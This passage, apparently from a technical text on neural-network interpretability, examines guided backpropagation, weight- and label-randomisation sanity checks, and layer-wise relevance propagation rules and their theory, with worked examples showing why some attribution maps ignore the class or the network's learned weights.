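A map can be sharp for reasons other than its quality, although sharper maps at first seemed better. Grün and colleagues compared several methods on VGG-16 and concluded that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest picture of the features that mattered for classification. They also compared four networks on two photographs and found that the networks with lower error rates had sharper maps.

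Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, ran a trained VGG-16 on a picture of a tabby cat and made maps for several randomly chosen classes. The gradient map changed a great deal from class to class, while the deconvolution and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. They argue that these two methods partly reconstruct the input image, regardless of the class chosen.

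Their proof concerns a small network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. All weights are independent random draws from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero. If $x_p$ is the image patch at position $p$, $w_i$ is filter $i$, and $v_{ip,k}$ is the weight from that filter and position to class $k$, the logit is

$$S_k = \sum_p \sum_i v_{ip,k}\,\text{ReLU}(w_i^\top x_p).$$

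Guided backpropagation sends the following signal back to patch $p$:

$$m_p = \sum_i \max(0, v_{ip,k})\;\mathbf{1}[w_i^\top x_p > 0]\; w_i.$$

A two-pixel patch shows what this sum does. Let the patch be (2, 0) and the filters be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The network has two copies of each filter, one with class weight 1 and one with class weight −1. Only the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) are active on this patch.

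| Method | What it adds up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | both copies of the active filters, with opposite signs | (0, 0) |
| Deconvolution | the positively weighted copy of all four filters | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | the positively weighted copy of the active filters | (2, 0) |

Guided backpropagation returns the patch itself. If we swap the signs of all the class weights to make a different class, it returns the same patch.

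Two things produce this result. The backward ReLU removes the negative class weights, so the two copies of a filter can't cancel. The forward mask leaves only filters that point roughly in the direction of the patch, and their components in other directions average out. With random weights of standard deviation $c$, the average over all filters is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,\mathbf{1}[w^\top x_p > 0]\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{x_p}{\lVert x_p \rVert}.$$

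Guided backpropagation returns each patch with its pattern intact but rescaled to a fixed length, which strengthens faint patches relative to bright ones. Adding up the overlapping patches gives an approximate copy of the photograph. In this network, the gradient and deconvolution sums average zero, so their maps are random noise after rescaling for display.

The averaging works only if there are many filters relative to the size of the patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that the required number is proportional to the number of weights in a filter divided by the square of the allowed error. For 3 × 3 filters over three colours, an error below 0.1 requires at most thousands of filters. A fully connected unit that takes a standard photograph as input has 150,528 weights, so the same formula would require about 15 million hidden units.

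This is why local connections matter, and the experiments support it. Guided backpropagation gave a recognisable map of the cat in a random convolutional network with 256 filters, but noise in a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. On a smaller 64 × 64 image, even a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units did not match a convolutional network with 64 filters.

Deconvolution needs max pooling to achieve the same effect. An active unit has a higher value than the inactive units in its pooling window, so the switches usually point to active units and act as a forward mask. The mask is imperfect because a switch selects a unit even when none in the window is active, and it leaves out an active unit when another is more active. Nie and colleagues suggest that these mismatches may explain the texture-like patterns in deconvolution maps. When they added a max-pooling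 layer to their random network, the deconvolution map changed from noise to a recognisable cat, while the other two maps stayed qualitatively the same. In a random VGG-16, which is much deeper, both deconvolution and guided backpropagation reproduced the fine detail of the photograph.

In a trained network the weights are no longer independent random numbers, so the proof doesn't apply directly. Many first-layer filters learn to detect edges, so patches without edges activate few units and disappear from the map, leaving a partial reconstruction. To explain why the reconstruction still doesn't depend on the class, Nie and colleagues note that two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have similar weight histograms, and infer that all units in that layer have nearly the same backward map. This inference is weak because two units can have the same histogram with their weights arranged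 completely differently.

Their measurements are more convincing. For 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they measured the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes. In both a random and a trained VGG-16, the average distance was much larger for gradients than for the other methods. They also altered a photograph of a panda almost invisibly, so that the network called it a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, but the deconvolution and guided maps hardly changed.

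In another experiment, Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights only up to a certain layer and left the rest random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, guided backpropagation filtered out more of the background. Once they had reached the last group of convolutional layers, loading the trained fully connected layers as well made almost no difference. This supports the claim that the map depends on what the convolutional layers have learned to let through, but doesn't show which of those patches counted for the class. That claim is narrower than Nie and colleagues' conclusion that guided backpropagation is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. Rules for layer-wise relevance propagation that keep only positive terms can lose class information too.

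### Randomising weights and labels

Randomising a trained network's weights shows whether a map depends on what the network learned. Sixt and colleagues did this with PatternAttribution, but Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had already applied the test to several widely used methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They also used a second test, which trains a network on shuffled labels.

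The weight test mainly used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. It randomised one block after another, from output to input, in 17 stages, and made a new map after each stage. The test compared each new map with the original using several measures. Rank correlation, computed on both signed and absolute values, measures how similarly the two maps order the pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. Another measure compares the orientations of edges.

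Guided backpropagation maps showed no change on any network or dataset, however much of the network was random. Neither did maps from guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided map by a Grad-CAM map. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights, so it would not have helped anyone detect a faulty model.

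The gradient map changed, and Adebayo and colleagues also count Grad-CAM as sensitive to the weights. However, Grad-CAM's result depends on the measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed near the top of the range, as did those of the two methods that failed.

With gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks were randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. When signs were included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline comes from the input, most obviously on handwritten digits, where blank pixels have a value of zero and so always give a product of zero. Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied images by random vectors instead of gradients, and the structure of the image still dominated. A heatmap of absolute values therefore discards the sign, which depended most on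 the trained weights.

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of two small datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), and trained networks on them until training accuracy exceeded 95%. These networks could only memorise the training examples, and they did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

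Gradient maps again changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. This time the guided maps also changed visibly, a milder result than in the weight test. But they still assigned positive values to most of a handwritten zero, so a viewer could easily mistake them for a sensible explanation. Gradient times input maps again had different signs but still showed a clear outline of the digit.

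Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that needs neither a model nor training data. Its output looks strikingly similar to a guided map. They also show that a convolutional network can draw edges without any training, even if we use the exact gradient. Their example applies one 3 × 3 filter to a grey image, passes the results through ReLUs, and adds them up. Away from the border, the derivative at pixel $(i,j)$ is

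$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl},$$

where $a$ is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. The value depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a uniform region the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so all pixels get the same value. At an edge the pattern changes, and the edge appears in the map. Passing the weight test in a deep network therefore doesn't guarantee that every outline in a gradient map reflects something the network learned.

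### The dispute over the tests

A trained network and a random one might produce the same map because the correct map is the same for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network might respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network should also respond to it, so their maps would agree even if the attribution method worked perfectly. Many ImageNet photographs have a similar problem, since they show a single object near the centre.

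Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding. The task determines both the trained model and the images on which we compare maps, so a test on one task can't separate the influence of the model from that of the images. They propose averaging over the tasks $t$ from which an image $x$ could have come,

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x),$$

where $S(x; M)$ is the map for model $M$, $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random model. A method that ignores the model would give zero for every task.

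They then designed tasks for which the correct map is known and differs from what a random network would highlight. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, and trained one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. In a third, they placed two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, in one image. The label depended only on the picture from one group of five classes, so the network had to learn to ignore the other picture.

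On the images with added shapes, both gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that the network needed, and the maps for the two networks differed. On the espresso and baboon image, the trained network's maps covered only the espresso, while those of a random network covered both pictures. Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye, so their evidence doesn't establish how often guided backpropagation highlights the right object in such images, but it does show that the method's maps can depend on the network's weights.

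These results are compatible with those of Nie and colleagues. A network that learns to ignore baboons can do so in its convolutional layers, and guided backpropagation depends on what those layers pass on. The comparisons are also between different networks, so they don't show that guided backpropagation can distinguish the evidence for two classes within a single network, which is where Nie and colleagues found that it fails.

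*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues against using the weight test to rank methods. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did poorly on that test. But when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image with a blurred copy, these methods predicted the effect on the network much better than gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients did. Several of the researchers had developed layer-wise relevance propagation and so had a stake in the outcome, but we can check their arguments independently.

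One argument concerns the similarity measure. For patches $A$ and $B$ from two maps, SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and $C_2$ is 0.01. A covariance of 0.8 gives 0.80, and a covariance of zero gives 0.005. The test counts low similarity as success, so a method that drew new random noise for each map would get a nearly perfect score.

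When Adebayo and colleagues calibrated SSIM, they found an average similarity of 0.00027 between a gradient map and random noise. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like noise, and Binder and colleagues argue that this helps them pass the weight-randomization test. We can't tell from a low SSIM score how much of the change came from the weights and how much from noise in the method.

Their other argument is that randomising part of a network should often leave some of its explanation unchanged. They write the network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ contains the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and $g$ contains the randomised layers on top. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, $f$ can't respond to it, whatever weights $g$ has. A faithful map should give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation.

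To illustrate this, Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 from layer 12 upwards with five random seeds and made maps by layer-wise relevance propagation. Uniform areas such as a lake and a lawn remained irrelevant, while faces, fingers and the outline of a fish remained visible. Networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, can change even less. When they randomised single layers of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class logits before and after were clearly correlated. A large change in the map would be a fault if the output had hardly changed.

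This explains similarity after partial randomisation, but Adebayo and colleagues continued until every weight was random, leaving no trained lower layers to preserve anything, and guided maps still didn't change. A random network may well respond to the same edges as a trained one, as Yona and Greenfeld suggest for simple images. But Nie and colleagues' analysis predicts that guided backpropagation will reproduce those edges for every class, including classes whose scores those edges lowered. Together with the direct comparisons between classes, this is good evidence against using guided backpropagation to explain a class score.

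Its success when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image is consistent with this. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and patches that get through the trained convolutional layers are likely to lie on it. Covering them would lower the class score even if the map looked the same for every class.

The corresponding test for a single hidden unit is to compare its map with those of other units on the same photograph. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Mahendran and Vedaldi found that some backpropagation methods don't distinguish well between neurons. A sharp guided backpropagation map is therefore weak evidence of what a unit responded to, unless the maps of other units in the layer look different.

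### Randomisation tests on video models

Researchers still use these tests on new architectures. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) applied them to VideoMamba, a video classifier that processes the patches of all frames in order and accumulates information in a running state. Their method, also called READ, splits the final state into one contribution per patch and projects each one onto the direction that affects the class logit. They compared it with Layer-CAM, integrated gradients and MambaLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation for this type of network. They did not include guided backpropagation.

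They made maps for 300 short clips of people handling objects, randomised all the weights, and correlated the new maps with the old ones. They also correlated the map for the predicted class with the map for the runner-up. In both tests, a lower correlation is better. The last column shows the score from a separate test on the same dataset, in which they removed and restored the highest-ranked patches. In that test, higher is better.

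| Method | Correlation after randomising weights | Correlation between top two classes | Removal and restoration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-CAM | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.302 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.217 |
| MambaLRP | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.474 |
| READ | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.390 |

All four methods pass the weight test easily. The test uses the absolute correlation, so a method can't pass just by reversing its signs. But the scores all fall between 0.01 and 0.06, which gives little reason to prefer one method to another. Integrated gradients had the lowest correlation in both tests and the lowest score for removal and restoration. Binder and colleagues had found the same kind of mismatch in image networks.

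Trędowicz and colleagues included a control that ranks patches at random. It got the worst possible correlation, 1.00, in both tests, but only because they used the same random map throughout. If they had drawn a new map each time, the control's correlation would have been close to zero, and it would have matched or beaten every real method.

The comparison between classes separates the methods better, but it depends on which class we choose. For MambaLRP, the correlation was 0.70 with the runner-up and only −0.09 with a random class. The runner-up is often a similar action with the same hands and objects, so the two classes may share much of their evidence. Such similarity doesn't explain the high correlations for Layer-CAM, whose maps for the predicted class and a random class still had correlations of 0.70 to 0.77 across three datasets and three model sizes. For READ, the correlations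 with a random class stayed within 0.06 of zero.

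## Layer-wise relevance propagation and its choice of rules

Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did poorly, as guided backpropagation did, when researchers randomised a network's weights. The problem comes from rules that people use in place of the basic proportional rule to get steadier heatmaps. The basic rule doesn't cause it, because in a ReLU network that rule gives the same map as gradient times input, provided the bias gets its own share of the relevance.

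### When contributions nearly cancel

The proportional rule divides each contribution by the sum of the contributions. In the earlier example, the contributions of 4 and −3.9 sum to 0.1, so a relevance of 1 became messages of 40 and −39. Suppose that unit also has a bias of 0.9, which we leave out of the sum. Its activation is then 1, equal to its relevance.

On a slightly different photograph, the contributions might be 3.9 and −4. The activation and relevance are now both 0.8, and the messages are −31.2 and 32. Both signs have flipped, although the forward calculation has hardly changed. Including the bias in the sum works much better, giving messages of 4 and −3.9 for the first photograph and 3.9 and −4 for the second. But the messages are still several times larger than the relevance being shared, and if this happens at many units, the heatmap will look noisy.

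### Four other rules

Bach and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, the epsilon rule, adds a constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator to push it away from zero. With $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ for the contribution of input $i$ to unit $j$,

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_h z_{hj} + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\sum_h z_{hj}\big)}\,R_j.$$

On the first photograph, $\varepsilon = 1$ reduces the messages to 3.64 and −3.55, which add up to only 0.09, so the constant has absorbed 91% of the relevance. A unit whose contributions add up to 7 would lose only an eighth. The rule therefore keeps the proportions between a unit's messages, but shrinks them most when the unit's contributions nearly cancel.

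The second remedy, the alpha-beta rule, doesn't lose relevance in this way. It divides the positive contributions by their own sum and the negative ones by theirs, so that neither sum can be small through cancellation. In the form that Samek and colleagues use,

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_h z_{hj}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_h z_{hj}^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,$$

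where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the positive and negative parts of a contribution. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ leaves only the positive contributions. This is the positive-only rule, or $z^+$ rule, and another method called excitation backpropagation uses it too.

The gamma rule is a compromise that favours positive contributions without discarding the negative ones. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trace it to a 2019 overview of layer-wise relevance propagation. For inputs that are never negative, such as ReLU activations, it is

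$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{\sum_h \big(z_{hj} + \gamma z_{hj}^+\big)}\,R_j.$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is the proportional rule, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the positive-only rule.

The table applies all of these rules to the earlier unit, which has a relevance of 5. Its first two positions contributed 1 and 3, the third contributed both 4 and −1, and the fourth contributed 0. The last column gives the messages for the near-cancellation on the first photograph. None of the sums include the bias.

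| Rule | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Contributions 4 and −3.9, relevance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.71 | 2.14 | 2.14 | 0 | 40, −39 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 0.625 | 1.875 | 1.875 | 0 | 3.64, −3.55 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.67 | 2 | 2.33 | 0 | 1.95, −0.95 |
| Positive-only | 0.625 | 1.875 | 2.5 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 1.25 | 3.75 | 0 | 0 | 2, −1 |

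All the alternative rules limit the large messages, but their results differ at position 3. For the same network and photograph, this position ranks first under the positive-only rule and receives no relevance under the alpha-beta rule.

Position 3 drops to zero because it contains the unit's only negative contribution. The alpha-beta rule assigns a total of −5 to the negative contributions, so channel B at position 3 receives all of it, which cancels the +5 of channel A. Channel B would still receive −5 if it had contributed −0.01 instead of −1. Bach and colleagues include the bias in these sums. Here, the bias of −2 would receive two thirds of the negative relevance, and position 3 would end up with 3.33.

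The notation can also cause mistakes, because Bach and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign and require $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so their $\beta$ has the opposite sign to the one above. One of their examples sets both parameters to 1/2. Those values would give channel B at position 3 of our example a relevance of +2.5, although it lowered the unit's activation.

The best parameters depend on the network. According to Samek and colleagues, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ produce sharp heatmaps and work well for a wide range of models. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* reports that these values worked well on CaffeNet, but the positive-only rule was more stable on GoogLeNet, which is deeper.

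### Different rules at different depths

Many people now use more than one rule in the same network. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes a combination that Kohlbrenner and others recommended as best practice, with the proportional rule in the fully connected layers at the top and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. An extended version adds a flat rule, which divides a unit's relevance equally among its inputs, in the lowest layer or layers. In our example the flat rule would give every position 1.25, including position 4, which contributed nothing. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a mixture of the proportional, epsilon and gamma rules under the same heading.

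*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* says that such mixtures work well in practice for image networks, and gives the positive-only rule in every hidden layer as the alternative default. That default has the advantage of no parameters to choose. For the mixtures, Sixt and Landgraf quote advice from the 2019 overview to inspect the network's layers and "to ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". This advice is reasonable for designing a display but less suited to finding out what made a unit fire, since the explanation a person finds easiest to understand may not be the one that describes the network.

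*EVO-LRP* (2025) instead chooses the rules' parameters by evolutionary search, scoring the resulting maps for faithfulness, sensitivity and sparseness. This makes the choice of parameters explicit, but the scores themselves still have to be chosen.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

The rules began as heuristics. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, tried to derive them from a general principle. They start with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by a straight line. If we choose a point $\tilde x$ where the score is zero, called a root point, the expansion is

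$$f(x) \approx \sum_p \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right|_{\tilde x} (x_p - \tilde x_p),$$

and each term is the relevance of one pixel. In their illustration, the function detects a building, and the root point is the same photograph with the building blurred out. The relevance then goes to the pixels that the blurring changed.

Searching for such a point for a whole network can be slow or fail. Bach and colleagues had also noted that the nearest root may look the same as the original photograph, which makes the difference between the two useless as an explanation. Montavon and colleagues therefore expand one unit at a time, because a formula is enough to find inputs that bring a single unit to the point of switching off.

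Suppose we start at the unit's actual inputs $x$ and move in some direction $v$ until its pre-activation is zero. The terms of the expansion are then

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij} v_i}{\sum_h w_{hj} v_h}\,R_j.$$

Each direction gives a different rule. Shrinking only the inputs with positive weights gives the positive-only rule. In our example, the positive contributions are 1, 3 and 4, the negative contribution is −1 and the bias is −2. Reducing the positive contributions by 62.5% leaves 0.375, 1.125 and 1.5, which balance the −3 from the other two terms. The amounts removed are 0.625, 1.875 and 2.5, the same as in the table.

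If we instead take the shortest route to a root, $v$ is the weight vector, and the rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. Position 4 then gets 1.63 of the 5 units of relevance. Its channel B has a large weight but an activation of zero, so the shortest route makes that activation negative, which is impossible for a ReLU output. Montavon and colleagues recommend this rule only for inputs that can take any value.

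Pixels have a minimum $l_i$ and a maximum $h_i$, so there is a separate rule for the first layer, which replaces the contribution $z_{ij}$ in the proportional rule by

$$x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-,$$

where $w^-$ is the negative part of the weight. A pixel with a positive weight gets credit for how far it lies above the minimum, and a pixel with a negative weight for how far it lies below the maximum. A pixel value of zero can therefore receive relevance, which is impossible with gradient times input.

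Montavon and colleagues prove that all three rules conserve relevance in a network with one hidden layer and biases of at most zero, and that none of them produces negative relevance. They acknowledge that having both properties is not enough to identify a good map.

In their first experiment, they trained such a network to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor digit from 4 to 9. All the methods they compared placed most of the relevance on the target digit. An ordinary Taylor expansion at a nearby root lost a large part of the total score, but the unit-by-unit version kept all of it. The rule for bounded pixels gave somewhat blurred but complete maps that aligned well with the digits.

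Extending the derivation to deeper networks requires another assumption. After the first backward step, a unit's relevance is no longer just its activation, so we don't know what function to expand. Samek and colleagues assume that the relevance equals the activation times a positive constant, $R_j = a_j c_j$. They argue that the constant for a unit in a lower layer depends only weakly on that unit's activation, which is one term among many in a large sum. If so, the same rules apply at every layer.

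### The choice of root points

Sixt and Landgraf argue that this theory doesn't justify the rules. They first object that the expansion is exact only if the root and the input lie in the same linear region, where the gradient is constant. If the root lies in a different region, the gradient there may have little to do with the function we want to explain. They prove that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region where the root may lie.

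Sixt and Landgraf checked this on an untrained network with three layers of ten units, using 1,000 random inputs. With the gamma rule at $\gamma = 1$, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input they were used to explain. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output was the same at the root as at the input, so the difference between the two points explained none of the output. We can infer little from a random network of this size about how often this happens in practice, but they only needed a counterexample. They expect larger networks to do worse, because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

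They make a similar objection to the condition on the biases. Montavon and colleagues kept biases at or below zero so that an input of all zeros would be a root. With a bias of −1, this input gives an output of zero, but the unit is off, so its gradient is also zero. The input is therefore in a different region from any input that activates the unit.

Their most important objection is that the theory leaves too much freedom. They prove that if the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the whole procedure reduces to the network's gradient times the difference between the input and its root. This is closely related to gradient times input, which deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to improve on. If the root points move with the input, their derivatives enter the calculation at the next layer down. The theory places almost no limits on these derivatives, so a suitable choice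 can produce any map.

The arithmetic for a single unit is still correct, and reducing the positive contributions by 62.5% does bring our example unit to the point of switching off. But removing 5 from position 3's positive contribution alone would do the same, as would lowering all the inputs together, and the theory gives no reason to prefer any one of these changes. Bach and colleagues' conservation condition had the same weakness, so the evidence for a rule has to come from how its maps behave.

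### Why later layers lose their influence

Sixt and colleagues had already found a serious problem with how those maps behave, which applies most clearly to the positive-only rule. In each layer, this rule multiplies the relevances by a matrix $Z_l^+$ whose entries say what share of each unit's relevance goes to each of its inputs. With $n$ layers, the map is

$$R^{(0)} = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, R^{(n)},$$

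where $R^{(n)}$ contains the score we want to explain. The shares are never negative, and this turns out to matter a great deal.

If we think of the columns of $Z_1^+$ as arrows, they all point into the same quadrant and form a cone, because their components are non-negative. Multiplying by $Z_2^+$ replaces these arrows with non-negative mixtures of them, which lie inside the original cone. Each further layer usually narrows the cone, until all the arrows point in nearly the same direction.

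A small matrix shows how quickly this can happen. Let

$$Z = \frac13\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^2 = \frac19\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^3 = \frac1{27}\begin{pmatrix} 14 & 13 \\ 13 & 14 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction. The cosine between the columns is 0.8, 0.976 and 0.997 for these three matrices. If one class puts all its relevance on the first of two upper units and another class puts all of it on the second, their maps after three layers are (0.519, 0.481) and (0.481, 0.519).

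When all the columns point the same way, the matrix has rank one, which means that we can write it as a single column $c$ times a single row $g^\top$. For any relevance $r$ arriving from above,

$$c\,g^\top r = (g^\top r)\,c.$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so the upper layers can make the map stronger or weaker or flip its sign, but they can't change its pattern. Most displays rescale the map, which removes the difference in strength.

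Matrices with negative entries don't have to behave like this. The columns of $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ are at right angles, and so are the columns of all its powers. The proportional rule keeps negative contributions, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one if the matrices approach a limit, apart from some special cases. One of these cases occurs in convolutional networks. A 1 × 1 convolution doesn't mix positions, so the relevances can only become alike within each position. Larger filters do mix positions, but more slowly than a fully connected layer. Real networks also have a limited number of layers, so we need measurements to know how close their products get to rank one.

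### Tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Sixt and colleagues tested both networks on 200 ImageNet validation photographs. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class using SSIM, the image similarity measure from the earlier randomisation tests. The similarity was very close to 1 for the methods affected by the problem and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. On a picture containing both a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the positive-only rule produced practically the same map for both animals in VGG-16.

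They then randomised the weights from the top layer down, and the affected methods still produced similar maps after some of the convolutional layers were random. They also confirmed that a bug in the code Adebayo and colleagues used had kept guided backpropagation maps identical when early layers were randomised. The earlier report that those maps never changed was therefore too strong, although guided backpropagation was also among the affected methods in the new tests.

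To find where the information disappears, they devised a measure called cosine similarity convergence. They replaced the relevances at an upper layer with two different sets of random numbers, propagated each set down through the network, and computed the cosine between the two at every layer. If the cosine approaches 1, the relevances at that layer no longer depend on those at the upper layer. They used five random vectors per photograph and, in convolutional layers, computed the cosine separately at each position.

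All the methods reached a cosine of at least 0.99 except the proportional rule and DeepLIFT, a method that explains changes from a reference input. The positive-only rule was among the fastest to converge, with a median cosine above 0.999999 even in a six-layer network. PatternAttribution converged more slowly. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ also converged, although it passes on negative relevance. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50. Larger values avoided convergence but produced noisy maps.

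These results are a reason to reconsider the advice about GoogLeNet. A map that hardly depends on the upper layers will look stable, which may explain some of the stability people saw with the positive-only rule.

DeepLIFT also separates positive and negative relevance, but at each linear layer it lets one turn into the other. For inputs that lie above their reference values, Sixt and colleagues write its rule as

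$$r^+_l = W_+^\top r^+_{l+1} + W_-^\top r^-_{l+1},$$

where $W_+$ and $W_-$ contain the positive and negative weights. The positive relevance in one layer depends on the negative relevance in the layer above, so the two don't form separate chains of non-negative matrices. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. This supports their explanation better than the comparison between methods does, because only one thing changed.

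The problem affects hidden units as well as classes. With the positive-only rule, we should expect nearly the same map for two units in a fully connected layer. Two convolutional units at different positions will still have different maps, since their receptive fields cover different pixels. But the maps for two channels at the same position may be hard to tell apart, and we usually want to know how channels differ.

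### A reply from a test with known answers

Arras and others defended the positive-only rule in 2022. They used computer-generated scenes of simple shapes and asked questions such as what colour an object is, so they knew which object each answer depended on. The rule highlighted the right object particularly well. They suggested that the problem might matter only in networks with very many layers.

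Sixt and Landgraf trained a network of the same kind, which answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, and made 1,000 maps with the positive-only rule. The map didn't visibly change when they explained a wrong answer instead of the right one, but it highlighted other objects when they asked a different question about the same scene.

The question can influence the map because the network combines it with the image features partway through. A new question changes the activations in the following layers, and the rule uses these activations to divide up the relevance. The answer comes from the last layer, which the map doesn't use. The map therefore shows the object that the question is about, but not what favoured "sphere" over "cube". Both results are correct, but a test that only checks whether the map falls on the right object can't distinguish them.

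### Mixed and contrastive rules

Using different rules at different depths partly solves the problem. The proportional rule in the fully connected layers lets information about the class reach the last convolutional layer. Kohlbrenner and others found that their maps changed from class to class, and Sixt and colleagues confirmed that these maps also change on VGG-16 when the weights are randomised. But the relevances start to converge at the first layer that uses the alpha-beta rule, so changing the class only brightens or darkens whole areas of the map and leaves the fine detail inside them the same.

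Sixt and Landgraf point out that if the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions, changing the class can alter the map only on an 8 × 8 grid. The map's coarse structure therefore depends on the class, but its fine detail doesn't. A viewer could easily mistake the sharp edges for evidence for the class.

The mixture didn't solve the problem on ResNet-50, where global average pooling gives every position of the last convolutional layer the same gradient. The final convolutions also work on a 7 × 7 grid, so a few 3 × 3 filters are enough to mix information from almost the whole image. The gamma rule keeps some negative entries, so the proof doesn't cover mixtures that use it instead. That alone doesn't show that they are safe, because the alpha-beta rule has negative entries too.

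Contrastive methods subtract one map from another. In 2018, Gu and others proposed making one map for the chosen class and another for all other classes together, scaling each so that its values add up to 1, subtracting the second from the first, and setting negative values to zero. The subtraction removes what the maps share, so it should bring out evidence specific to the chosen class.

In our three-layer example, the two maps were almost identical, but subtracting (0.481, 0.519) from (0.519, 0.481) gives (0.037, −0.037), which clearly separates the two units. However, the difference shrinks by a factor of three with every layer. After 15 layers it would be about 0.00000007, roughly the size of a rounding error in the 32-bit numbers that many networks use. Sixt and colleagues conclude that subtraction doesn't solve the underlying problem.

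In the last fully connected layer, contrastive excitation backpropagation runs the positive-only rule on both the real weights and their negatives and subtracts the results. This avoids having to recover a tiny difference at the end. But Sixt and colleagues expect the maps to become insensitive to the class again if the network has more fully connected layers below that one. *EVO-LRP* subtracts a map for all classes from the map for one class, adds together maps tuned for different scores, and cuts off the most extreme 1% of values at each end. The paper supports its claim that this gives sharper and more meaningful maps partly with a side-by-side comparison, which can't show whether the detail depends on the class.

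Subtraction also changes what the map explains, as starting from a logit difference does. A patch of fur that supports "cat" and "dog" equally disappears from a contrastive map, even though it contributed to the "cat" score.

### The backward pass as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the rules in a way that tracks the routes relevance takes through a network. It treats the backward pass as a game between two players who move from the output towards the pixels. The player whose turn it is stops at an inactive unit and continues at an active one. Each further step goes through a positive or negative contribution, and a negative one passes the turn to the opponent.

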